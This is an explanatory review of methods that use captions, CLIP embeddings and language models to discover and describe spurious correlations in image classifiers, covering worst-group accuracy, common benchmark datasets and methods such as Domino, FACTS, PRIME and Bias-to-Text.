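# Using captions and language models to discover spurious correlations in image classifiers, and the limits of text-dependent discovery

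## What is a spurious correlation in an image classifier, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as the kind of bird it shows or whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The network learns from labelled images, and training rewards the use of any visual cue that predicts the label. A spurious correlation is a link between a visual cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. A classifier that relies on such a link is right when the cue and label appear together and tends to fail when they don't. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall well-known cases. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another recognised wolves by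 the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector relied on markers in the X-rays that differed between hospitals. This reliance is also called shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because the test images usually contain the same correlation as the training images. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) gives typical figures. A standard network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds is 97.3% accurate on average, but only 62.6% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. A network that separates blond from non-blond celebrities is 94.9% accurate on average, but 47.7% accurate on its worst combination, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

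### Worst-group accuracy and three recurring test sets

The lower figure in each pair is the worst-group accuracy. To compute it, a researcher splits the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and attribute, works out the accuracy inside every group and reports the lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correctly classified images in group } g}{\text{all images in group } g}$$

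Two classes and one attribute with two values give four groups. The calculation requires an attribute label for every test image, and few datasets include these labels. Researchers studying spurious correlations therefore repeatedly use the same few datasets.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which the background is a deliberately added cue of known strength. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

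CelebA is a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. The correlation arises naturally because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

The third set, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. The relevant label is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The cue is a chest tube, also called a chest drain, which doctors commonly use to treat the condition. This cue is also natural, a by-product of routine hospital care. One weakness of the labels is that they come from radiology reports and not from a check of each image, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out.

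Average accuracy on Waterbirds can be 97.3% even when accuracy on one group is 62.6%, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. The test set has equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds, but waterbirds on land have a weight of only about 1.2%, so 62.6% accuracy on that group lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. The networks had also classified practically every training image correctly, including the rare ones, so the failure appeared only on new images. A plausible explanation is that the network memorised the few exceptions and used the background for the rest.

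Worst-group accuracy depends on the details of training, so small differences between papers mean little. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, or 6.7% if they stop after one pass through the data, and *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports 69.1%.

The X-ray example shows why a low score for one group can matter more than a high average. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing network for the NIH images. It used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces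 in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected these easier cases. But patients with a drain are already being treated, and a hospital would want the software to catch the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

The gap alone does not prove that the network relies on the drain. As Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note, images with drains also had more reliable labels, which could account for part of the difference. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence by comparing pneumothorax classifiers' confidence on images with and without a drain. Confidence was higher with a drain across datasets and sexes, even in images that showed no pneumothorax, which better labels for the diseased cases would hardly explain.

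### Bias, error slices and how to score their discovery

"Bias" has many meanings in this literature. Here it means an attribute whose presence or absence systematically changes a classifier's error rate within a class. Kim and colleagues look for attributes that accompany mistakes, such as "man" among the blond faces that a network gets wrong. Ghosh and colleagues look for attributes that are present when the classifier is right and missing when it is wrong, such as the chest tube. The two descriptions often refer to the same correlation.

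An error slice is a set of images from one class that share an attribute and on which the classifier does much worse than on the class as a whole. The threshold is a convention, and Ghosh and colleagues require the error rate to exceed that of the whole class by at least 10%. Pneumothorax cases without a chest tube and waterbirds on land are both error slices. Error slices can also have causes other than spurious correlations. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes slices that are rare in the training data, such as photographs taken at night, and slices where many labels are wrong. An error slice is therefore a reason to suspect a spurious correlation, but further checks are needed to confirm it.

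Slice discovery is the task of finding error slices without being told in advance which attribute defines them. A method receives a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and it returns several candidate slices. To see whether the candidates are any good, researchers run the method on data where they know the true slices and have kept them from the method. The usual score is Precision@10. For each candidate, the method ranks images by how strongly they belong to it, and the evaluator counts how many of the top ten fall in a given true slice. Each true slice then gets credit for its best-matching candidate only:

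$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{\text{members of true slice } i \text{ in the top ten of candidate } j}{10}$$

where *l* is the number of true slices. Suppose a dataset has two of them, say waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The best candidate for the waterbirds has 8 true members among its top ten, and the best candidate for the landbirds has 5. The score is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. Useless extra candidates would not lower it, and the score is silent on whether anyone could say what the ten images have in common.

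### Four tools that connect images with words

A captioner is a model that takes an image and writes a short description of it, such as "a bird perched on a branch in a bamboo forest". Captioning takes little compute, and Kim and colleagues captioned the 19,867 validation images of CelebA in about half an hour on one graphics card. The captions form a text corpus from which a method draws its candidate biases. In medicine, radiologists' reports can replace the captions.

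A joint image-text embedding is a space of vectors in which an image and a sentence describing it lie close together. CLIP, whose original version OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, is the best-known model that produces one. It has two parts: an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

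$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, in a two-dimensional space (real ones have hundreds of dimensions), a photograph might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), the sentence "a bird in a forest" (0.8, 0.6), and "a bird on a lake" (1, 0). The photograph's similarity is 0.96 to the forest sentence and 0.60 to the lake sentence, so the forest sentence is the better match. Similarities can be used to rank sentences for one image or images for one sentence. Averaging them over many images shows whether a word is closer to the images a classifier gets wrong than to those it gets right.

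The embedding can also serve as a classifier without further training. One writes a sentence for each class and picks the class whose sentence is nearest to the image. These classifiers have spurious correlations too, even when the models are large. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models. In comparisons where only model size changed, larger models gained an average of 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but lost an average of 0.6 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars, a set in which both the background and a second object mislead. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with about as many gains as losses, so they are better read as showing no reliable benefit from size than as showing harm. A vision-language model used to discover bias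 may therefore have some of the same spurious correlations it is meant to detect.

A large language model (LLM) works on text alone. It can read a few hundred captions and propose what they have in common, including a theme that no single word expresses. Ghosh and colleagues use GPT-4o this way, without giving it any images. An instruction-tuned vision-language model takes an image together with a written request and answers in text, so a researcher can ask about the background or about medical devices instead of relying on what a captioner happens to include. Examples are LLaVA for everyday photographs and CheXagent for chest X-rays.

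### Why put a bias into words?

Before these tools were common, a practitioner who suspected a spurious correlation would often look at heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's decision. A heat map shows only a location, so the viewer must work out what is there and whether it should matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artificial cue to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to a clean image switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to supply images containing it, but they also tended to highlight it in networks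 that did not use it. None of the heat-map methods worked reliably for the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment, using different kinds of explanation. Participants who had not been told about a possible spurious cue did not conclusively reject the defective networks, whichever explanation they used. Among those who had been warned, only the users of one method did, and that method tests for concepts that the user names beforehand. The results suggest that heat maps are better for confirming a suspected cue than for discovering an unknown one, but they do not show that heat maps are useless, because the study tested only a few explanation methods and used artificial cues.

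Another approach is to review the classifier's errors. A radiologist found the chest drain correlation this way, after noticing how many of the cases the network missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a simple clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax images, though someone with training still had to identify what distinguished the groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few.

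The remaining option is to label attributes in advance and compare error rates. Researchers can use these labels to repair a classifier as well as test it. In the comparison in *SAGE* (2026), training aimed directly at the worst group reaches about 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89% on CelebA. Another method, which retrains a classifier on its early mistakes, gets 81.1% on CelebA with group labels for the validation images and 40.6% without any. Knowing the attribute evidently helps a lot. But someone must first think of it and then annotate thousands of images, which Delzer and Bender describe as often infeasible.

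Describing correlations in words could avoid both difficulties. A phrase such as "bamboo forest" needs little interpretation, and nobody has to list it beforehand if a captioner produces it unprompted. The same phrase can also be used to find the affected images through a joint embedding of images and text, which supplies the missing group labels. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for image search in *SPELUNKA*, where they compare how often captions mention an object in the top results and in the whole collection.

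Their analysis also shows how captioning errors affect the measurement. Let α be the share of images containing an object in which the captioner mentions it, and β the share of images without the object in which the captioner mentions it anyway. The expected difference in mentions between two sets of images is then (α − β) times the true difference in how often the object appears. Captioning errors therefore shrink the expected difference but keep its direction, provided that α is larger than β. If the captioner never mentions the object, α and β are both zero, and the measured difference is zero however large the true one is.

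Metadata, meaning recorded facts about an image such as patient age or scanner settings, can fill some gaps, but only for attributes that someone recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that analysis by recorded attributes cannot detect properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. This leaves open what a method that reads text can find when no caption, report or log mentions the cue.

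## How can a classifier's errors be grouped first and described in words afterwards?

The first methods to describe a classifier's errors in words, published in 2022 and 2023, started from images rather than captions. They looked for groups of difficult images in a joint image-text embedding, usually CLIP's, then searched for a phrase that fit each group.

### Domino

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino, the first slice discovery method that also described its slices in words. It uses the classifier's predictions and needs no access to its inner workings. CLIP first turns each image into a vector. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of clusters and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each one. Unlike an ordinary mixture model, Domino's uses the true labels and the predictions as well as the vectors, so a cluster tends to hold images that look alike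 and that the classifier got wrong in the same way.

Let $z_i$ be the vector of image *i*, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's prediction. Domino chooses the clusters $S_1, \dots, S_k$ that maximise

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The four factors are the cluster's share of all images and the probabilities of the vector, the label and the prediction within that cluster. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose an image's vector is 100 times as probable in cluster A as in cluster B, but the classifier's prediction for it is three times as probable in B, and all else is equal. With γ = 1, the odds favour A by 100 to 3. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the factor of 3 grows to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the image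 goes to B. A high γ favours clusters full of errors, even if their images have little in common, while a low γ favours coherent clusters, even if the classifier handles them well. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which labels and predictions disagree most. To describe a cluster, it averages the cluster's image vectors and subtracts the average for the most common class in the cluster, which removes what the whole class has in common. It then compares the result with the vectors of phrases from a prepared list and picks the phrase with the largest dot product. Suppose a cluster of birds in a forest has the average (0.8, 0.6), the class of all birds has (0.8, 0.2), and the phrases "bird" and "forest" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without subtraction,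 "bird" scores 0.8 and "forest" scores 0.6, so Domino would pick "bird", which applies to the whole class. After subtraction, the cluster's vector is (0, 0.4), so it picks "forest".

To test the method, the researchers assembled 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one known slice on which the classifier did badly. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays, and 30 used recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Domino found the known slices in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the researchers also checked the descriptions. When the slice came from a correlation, the top-ranked phrase out of thousands was the slice's name or a synonym in 41.0% of cases, and the name was among the top ten in 55.4%.

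Domino's clustering helped most with slices that were rare in the training data. For correlation slices, the much simpler method of sorting images by true and predicted label did better. This puts all the waterbirds mistaken for landbirds in one group. If a classifier relies heavily on the background, that group will consist mostly of waterbirds on land, so clustering adds little. Sorting does not describe the groups in words, however. Kim and colleagues, who compare their method with Domino, get descriptions by captioning the misclassified images directly.

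### Directions and amplified shortcuts

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replaced the clusters with a single straight cut. For each class they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, to predict from an image's CLIP vector whether the original classifier would get it right. The direction perpendicular to the boundary then runs from easy images to hard ones. They scored captions along the same direction. If *c* is the vector of a specific caption, such as "a photo of a person who has a moustache", and *r* that of a generic one, "a photo of a person", the score is

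$$h\!\left(\frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}\right), \qquad h(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where *w* and *b* are the learned direction and offset. The caption with the lowest score describes the hardest images.

In their main test, Jain and colleagues used a network that classified celebrities as young or old. Its training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images the method examined but 89% of those it flagged as likely errors. The support vector machine also predicted errors on held-out images more accurately when the planted correlation was stronger, so its accuracy can serve as a warning sign when nobody knows whether a bias exists. However, the method finds only one direction per class, so it can capture only one failure in each. Jain and colleagues leave separating several failures to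 future work.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) returns to clustering, but first makes the classifier worse so that its reliance on a shortcut is easier to detect. Memorising exceptions can hide a network's reliance on a cue, so FACTS trains a network with a heavy penalty on large weights. This restricts the network to simple rules, and the simplest is often the shortcut. On one dataset, the gap in training accuracy between images that followed the correlation and images that broke it was 0.1 percentage points for a standard network and 23 points for the restricted one. FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP vectors and the restricted network's full set of output scores. Domino uses only the predicted label in place of those scores.

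The benefit showed on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. Yenamandra and colleagues arranged it so that each of six classes usually appeared in one setting, which left five rare settings per class to discover. The Precision@10 scores, with the strongest version of the NICO++ correlation, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
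| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

Waterbirds and CelebA, which have at most one hidden slice per class, were apparently too easy to show a difference between FACTS and Domino. Precision@10 also makes all three methods look better than they are, because it covers only ten images per slice. When Yenamandra and colleagues measured how much of each true NICO++ slice the best-matching cluster recovered, FACTS averaged 34% and Domino 15%. FACTS forms its clusters with a deliberately biased network, so users still have to check whether the classifier they intend to use fails on the same slices.

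### Testing with sentences in place of images

All these methods can find only failures that occur in the available images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) avoids that limit with DrML, which tests a classifier on sentences. DrML applies only to classifiers that take CLIP's image vectors as input. Since CLIP's text vectors have the same number of dimensions, a user can give the classifier the vector for "a photo of a waterbird in a bamboo forest" and see which label it predicts.

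It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP keeps images and sentences in separate regions of the space. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the two regions is nearly the same everywhere. If *x* is an image's vector and *y* that of its caption, then *x* − *y* is roughly a constant vector *g*. Images also hardly differ from one another along *g*, so that direction does not help to tell classes apart. Under idealised versions of these conditions, the researchers proved that a linear classifier trained with a squared error and a penalty on large weights ends up with weights *w* at right angles to *g*. The score for the caption is then

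$$w \cdot y = w \cdot (x - g) = w \cdot x - w \cdot g = w \cdot x$$

which is the score for the image. In practice the match is looser. A linear classifier that recognised 80 kinds of object reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.68 on images and 0.54 on their captions. Subtracting the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the captions closed the gap and raised the second figure to 0.62.

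On Waterbirds, DrML used sentences to predict an accuracy of 32.6% for waterbirds on land and 70.3% for landbirds on water. The actual accuracies were 32.3% and 65.2%. But DrML can also predict errors that don't occur. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise shapes using only orange triangles and green squares. DrML correctly predicted that the classifier would do poorly on green triangles, but it also predicted 50% accuracy on pink triangles, where the classifier achieved 99%. Sentences are therefore an easy way to decide which images to collect, but the predictions still need to be checked on those images.

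### The limits of a prepared list

Domino, the failure directions and DrML can name a bias only if someone has put suitable words on a list. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues inserted the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into "a photo of". For CelebA, they had a language model fill the gaps in about thirty templates and kept 10,000 of the results. For X-rays, they used text from radiologists' reports. With lists this broad, a method can pick a phrase that is only close to the right description. When Jain and colleagues ran Domino on their celebrity classifier, it described a slice of women as "a photo of carole lombard", after a film star of the 1930s, so a reader has to infer that the phrase points to gender.

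Jain and colleagues wrote narrower lists by hand. Their captions for CelebA combined "old" or "young" with "man" or "woman" and with facial features that the dataset already labels, so the list included the correct answer from the start. In another test they made one kind of animal or object scarce in each of twenty categories, and the method ranked the scarce kind first in 80% of them. But the list for each category held only its five possible kinds, such as beaver and dolphin for aquatic mammals. On ImageNet they found that a classifier's accuracy on tench, a freshwater fish, depended on whether a person was holding it, but "with a person" was one of the few phrases they had prepared for fish.

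They kept the lists narrow because a support vector machine trained only on pictures of fish gives unreliable scores to captions about anything else, so unrelated phrases could score highest by accident. They leave better ways of generating captions to future work. DrML also depends on a prepared list, since its user must define the attributes before combining them into sentences, and Zhang and colleagues add that texture and object orientation are hard to put into words. FACTS needs no list, because it takes its slice names from frequent words in generated captions. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, apply Domino's mixture model without its phrase lists to chest X-rays together with their reports and metadata.

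### Mixed clusters and the case for tagging first

Even a perfect list would not help if the images in a cluster had nothing in common. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) used the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA to test whether images that are close in CLIP's space share attributes. Pairs of faces that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than random pairs 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if distance were unrelated to shared attributes. Distance is therefore informative but unreliable, and a cluster built on it will usually include images that lack the attribute in question.

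Domino's descriptions can be odd. Those for foxes that a classifier got wrong included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale", and those for cats included "a photo of the tehsil leader", a local official in South Asia. These are selected examples, and Rezaei and colleagues set Domino to return about as many slices as their own method, 132 on this dataset, which may have led it to describe weak clusters. Other phrases on the same lists, such as "a photo of the arctic" for foxes, make sense.

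Their method, PRIME, reverses the order. A tagging model first labels every image with words such as "black", "branch" or "snow". PRIME then goes through the combinations of up to four tags within each class and reports a set of tags *S* if enough images carry all of them and two conditions hold:

$$A_S \le A_{\text{class}} - a \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{S \setminus t} \ge A_S + b \ \text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } S$$

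Here *A* is the classifier's accuracy on the images, $S \setminus t$ is the set without tag *t*, and *a* and *b* are thresholds, typically 30 percentage points for *a* and 2.5 to 10 for *b*. The second condition removes tags that contribute nothing. One classifier recognised apes 86% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" all applied. On new images, accuracy was 69% to 73% with any one of these tags and 55% to 56% with any two, so a search for single words would have understated the problem.

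With about 100 tags per class there are some four million combinations, and a few will show a drop in accuracy by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked their findings on new images, where 86% of the 132 combinations still showed a drop of at least 25 points. PRIME's weak point is its tagging model, which limits what the method can describe, as the phrase list does in other methods. On 100 butterfly photographs, the model found 82% of the tags that applied. Tags can also be ambiguous, since "white" could describe the fox or something behind it. Rezaei and colleagues accept that PRIME will work less well on specialised images such as X-rays until someone trains a tagging model for them.

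### Does the description concern the classifier?

Except in DrML, the words come from an embedding, captioning or tagging model that the classifier under examination does not use. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that explanations from such outside models are only indirectly related to the source of an error and may add their own biases. They work instead with classifiers that compute their answers from named concepts.

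The earlier researchers also tried grouping images by the classifier's own internal vectors. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, this lowered Precision@10 by nearly 15 points compared with CLIP. Jain and colleagues also got worse results, which they attribute to memorisation. A network that has memorised its few training images of old women may represent them quite differently from images of old women it has never seen. The case for an outside embedding is weaker for spurious correlations. In the Domino tests on these, the classifier's own vectors performed much closer to CLIP's, presumably because a network that relies on a cue has to represent it. In FACTS, the restricted network's output scores alone reached 0.58 on NICO++, compared with 0.38 for CLIP vectors alone and 0.62 for both together.

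Jain and colleagues checked their descriptions against the classifier's behaviour. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was lower on the test images closest to a "hard" caption than on those closest to an "easy" one. Images close to the hard captions derived from one network were also hard for networks of other designs, which suggests that the captions describe the data at least as much as any particular classifier. Neither result identifies the cause of the errors. If a classifier does badly on white cats on grass, the cause could be the colour, the grass, or something that tends to appear with both but is not mentioned in any caption on the list.

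## How can captions of misclassified images name a bias?

Bias-to-Text (B2T), a method by Kim and colleagues, uses a captioning model to describe the images of one class that a classifier gets wrong, then looks for words that recur in the descriptions. It does not require clusters or a prepared list of phrases.

### From captions to scored keywords

The captioner, ClipCap, writes a sentence for each image. YAKE, an algorithm that ranks the words and short phrases in a text by statistics such as frequency and position, then picks up to 20 keywords of at most three words each from the captions of the misclassified images. Finally, CLIP gives each keyword *a* a score:

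$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the class's misclassified and correctly classified images, and sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in a set. A positive score means the keyword is closer to the misclassified images. For CelebA, extracting the keywords took 5 seconds and scoring them took 33.

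The published scores run as high as 7, but two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so Kim and colleagues must have multiplied the similarities by something, presumably 100, as CLIP does internally. On that scale, a keyword with an average similarity of 0.25 to the misclassified images and 0.23 to the correctly classified ones scores 2.

The score is needed because frequent words are often uninformative. ClipCap describes all kinds of birds as "biological species", so "species" and "biological" top the list of frequent words for misclassified waterbirds. The captioner uses them for correctly classified birds too, so they can't explain the errors. "Species" scores −0.05 for waterbirds, while "forest" scores 2.12. For blond celebrities, "man" ranks only 17th in Kim and colleagues' list of frequent words, well behind "actor" and "film", but has the highest score.

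With all vectors scaled to length one, the formula simplifies. The average of many dot products with *a* is the dot product of *a* with the average vector, so

$$s(a) = a \cdot (\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}})$$

where the two μ's are the average vectors of the misclassified and the correctly classified images. B2T thus compares every keyword with one direction per class, much as Jain and colleagues do, except that it subtracts two averages instead of training a support vector machine.

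### A worked example

Kim and colleagues' classifier recognises 86.0% of the blond celebrities in the validation set. These are some of the 20 keywords for that class, with the classifier's accuracy on the images whose captions contain each one:

| Keyword | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| artist | 0.16 | 69.6% |
| comedy | 0.16 | 88.2% |
| hair | 0.02 | 91.2% |
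| model | −0.19 | 95.5% |
| actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |

"Man" stands out on both measures. "Player" probably reflects the same bias, because the captioner tends to assign people an occupation and the published examples of hockey and football players are pictures of men. "Actress" has the lowest score because the blond celebrities that the classifier labels correctly are mostly women. Small positive scores mean little, because "artist" and "comedy" have the same score but very different accuracies.

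For comparison, the classifier correctly labels 97.2% of the images of people who aren't blond. No keyword for this class scores above 0.50, and accuracy is at least 93.2% for every keyword. B2T still returns 20 keywords, so a list of keywords alone isn't evidence of a bias.

### What the score misses

The classifier correctly classifies only 50.0% of the waterbird images whose captions contain "bird in flight", compared with 75.6% of all waterbirds, even though the phrase's score of −0.27 suggests no problem. Similarly, among the landbirds, "species in flight" scores −0.92, but accuracy is 44.4% on images with that phrase and 89.9% for the whole class.

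Misclassified images tend to be poor examples of their class, so words for the class get low scores. "Bird" scores −0.36 for waterbirds and −1.64 for landbirds, and it lowers the scores of phrases that contain it. "Flight" alone scores 0.23 for landbirds, more than a point higher than "species in flight".

The score depends on how common an attribute is as well as how much it harms accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 75 of 100 waterbirds right. It misclassifies 16 of the 40 birds in a forest and two of the four in flight, so its accuracy is lower on the flying birds (50%) than on the forest birds (60%). But forests appear in 64% of the errors and 32% of the correct images, a difference of 32 percentage points, while flight appears in 8% and 2.7%, a difference of about 5. If each word raises the similarity equally wherever it applies, "forest" will score six times as high as "flight".

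A keyword's accuracy can also mislead when few captions contain it. Every keyword comes from the caption of at least one misclassified image, so a keyword that occurs in only one caption has an accuracy of 0%, and one that occurs in two can't exceed 50%. Kim and colleagues don't give the number of images behind each keyword, so "bird in flight" could reflect a real weakness or a few chance errors.

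To support the score, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 with subgroup accuracy on Waterbirds, meaning that the classifier does worse on images whose keywords score higher. The correlation is much weaker over the full list of 20 keywords for each class, at about −0.6 for landbirds, −0.5 for blond celebrities and −0.1 for waterbirds. Rare keywords account for part of the gap, and dropping the two waterbird keywords with 0% accuracy strengthens the waterbird correlation to −0.4.

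The choice of measure probably matters too. Kim and colleagues' plots for landbirds and blond celebrities, where the correlations are −0.98 and −0.97, compare the score with an area under the ROC curve rather than with plain accuracy. That area seems to come from ranking images by their similarity to the keyword. If so, both quantities depend on the same similarities and are almost bound to agree. The score is therefore a reasonable way to sort candidates, but a user should also look at the accuracy and the number of images for each candidate.

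### Clues that need interpretation

B2T usually finds the bias in datasets where one is already known. It returns the keywords "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch" for misclassified waterbirds, and "ocean", "beach" and "boat" for misclassified landbirds. It returns "illustration" and "drawing" for ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. But when Kim and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with copies covered in artificial frost, the top keywords were "room", "glass" and "window", and "frost" was not in the top ten. The captioner had apparently misidentified the frost as a view through a window.

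Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes. An ordinary ImageNet classifier recognised 60.7% of its wardrobes but none of those with "cave" in the caption. These came from poor households, where clothes may hang in a dark corner or a bare room. The classifier also recognised 46.0% of toilets overall but none with "hole" in the caption. No caption mentions income, and "cave" is inaccurate, so a person has to look at the images the keyword picks out and work out what they have in common.

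Kim and colleagues also examined the ImageNet classes on which a CLIP model, used as a classifier, did worst. The model recognised 30.0% of ants but only 20.9% of those with "flower" in the caption, and it often mistook ants on flowers for bees. "Bee" was itself a keyword, presumably because the captioner made the same mistake. The captioner, ClipCap, is built on CLIP, and another CLIP model computes the scores, so in this experiment the tools could share the weaknesses of the classifier being tested.

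Other keywords raise doubts about the labels. The classifier recognised 70.8% of the images labelled "horizontal bar", the gymnastics apparatus, but only 6.3% of those with "swings" in the caption. The score of 7.01 for "swings" is the highest in any of the published lists. A playground picture labelled "horizontal bar" may contain both objects, or the label may be wrong, and the score doesn't indicate whether the classifier or the annotator made the error.

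### From keywords to retraining

Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to supply missing group labels. They used CLIP to label each CelebA training image by whether it showed a man, and each Waterbirds training image by whether its background was closer to the land keywords or the water keywords. They then retrained the classifiers with the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% with ordinary training to 90.4% on CelebA, and from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds. The same kind of training with true group labels gives about the same accuracy.

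The approach also worked on MetaShift, where the training images mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors. B2T returned "street" and "parked" for misclassified cats, and "room" and "sleeping" for misclassified dogs. When the rare combinations made up 12% of the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.0% to 74.5%, compared with 77.8% using true labels. When they made up 1%, it rose from 37.5% to 51.6%, compared with 52.6% using true labels. With ten classes instead of two, the gains were about two percentage points, and true labels did little better.

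These results also depend on manual work. Someone had to choose which of the 20 keywords defined a group, and Kim and colleagues added sentence templates for each dataset, such as "bird on a [group name]". Choosing keywords is easy when the benchmark's bias is already known. A poor choice may do little harm to retraining, since adding the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" hardly changed the CelebA result.

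Human choice also affects the comparison with earlier methods. Kim and colleagues measured how well each method could pick out blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and B2T clearly outperformed both Domino and the failure directions. But B2T used CLIP with the chosen keywords, while Domino and the failure directions had to separate the groups without keywords. The experiment shows that a good keyword finds the affected images better than a cluster does, but it gives less evidence of how often an unaided user would choose that keyword.

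El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting B2T*, repeated the work with the published code and their own implementations. They confirmed that B2T can extract bias keywords from the captions of misclassified images, that it can tell whether a word represents a bias, and that it outperforms other discovery methods. They only partly confirmed that adding the keywords to CLIP's class descriptions makes CLIP a better classifier. They rejected the claim that B2T identifies labelling errors, because it did not find relevant ones. This fits the "swings" example, where a high score shows that something is wrong with a group of images but not whether the labels are at fault.

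### Outside the benchmarks

Like Domino, B2T can find only failures that occur in the available images, so the images must include cases that break the correlation. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) notes that Waterbirds and CelebA meet this condition but that more general datasets rarely do.

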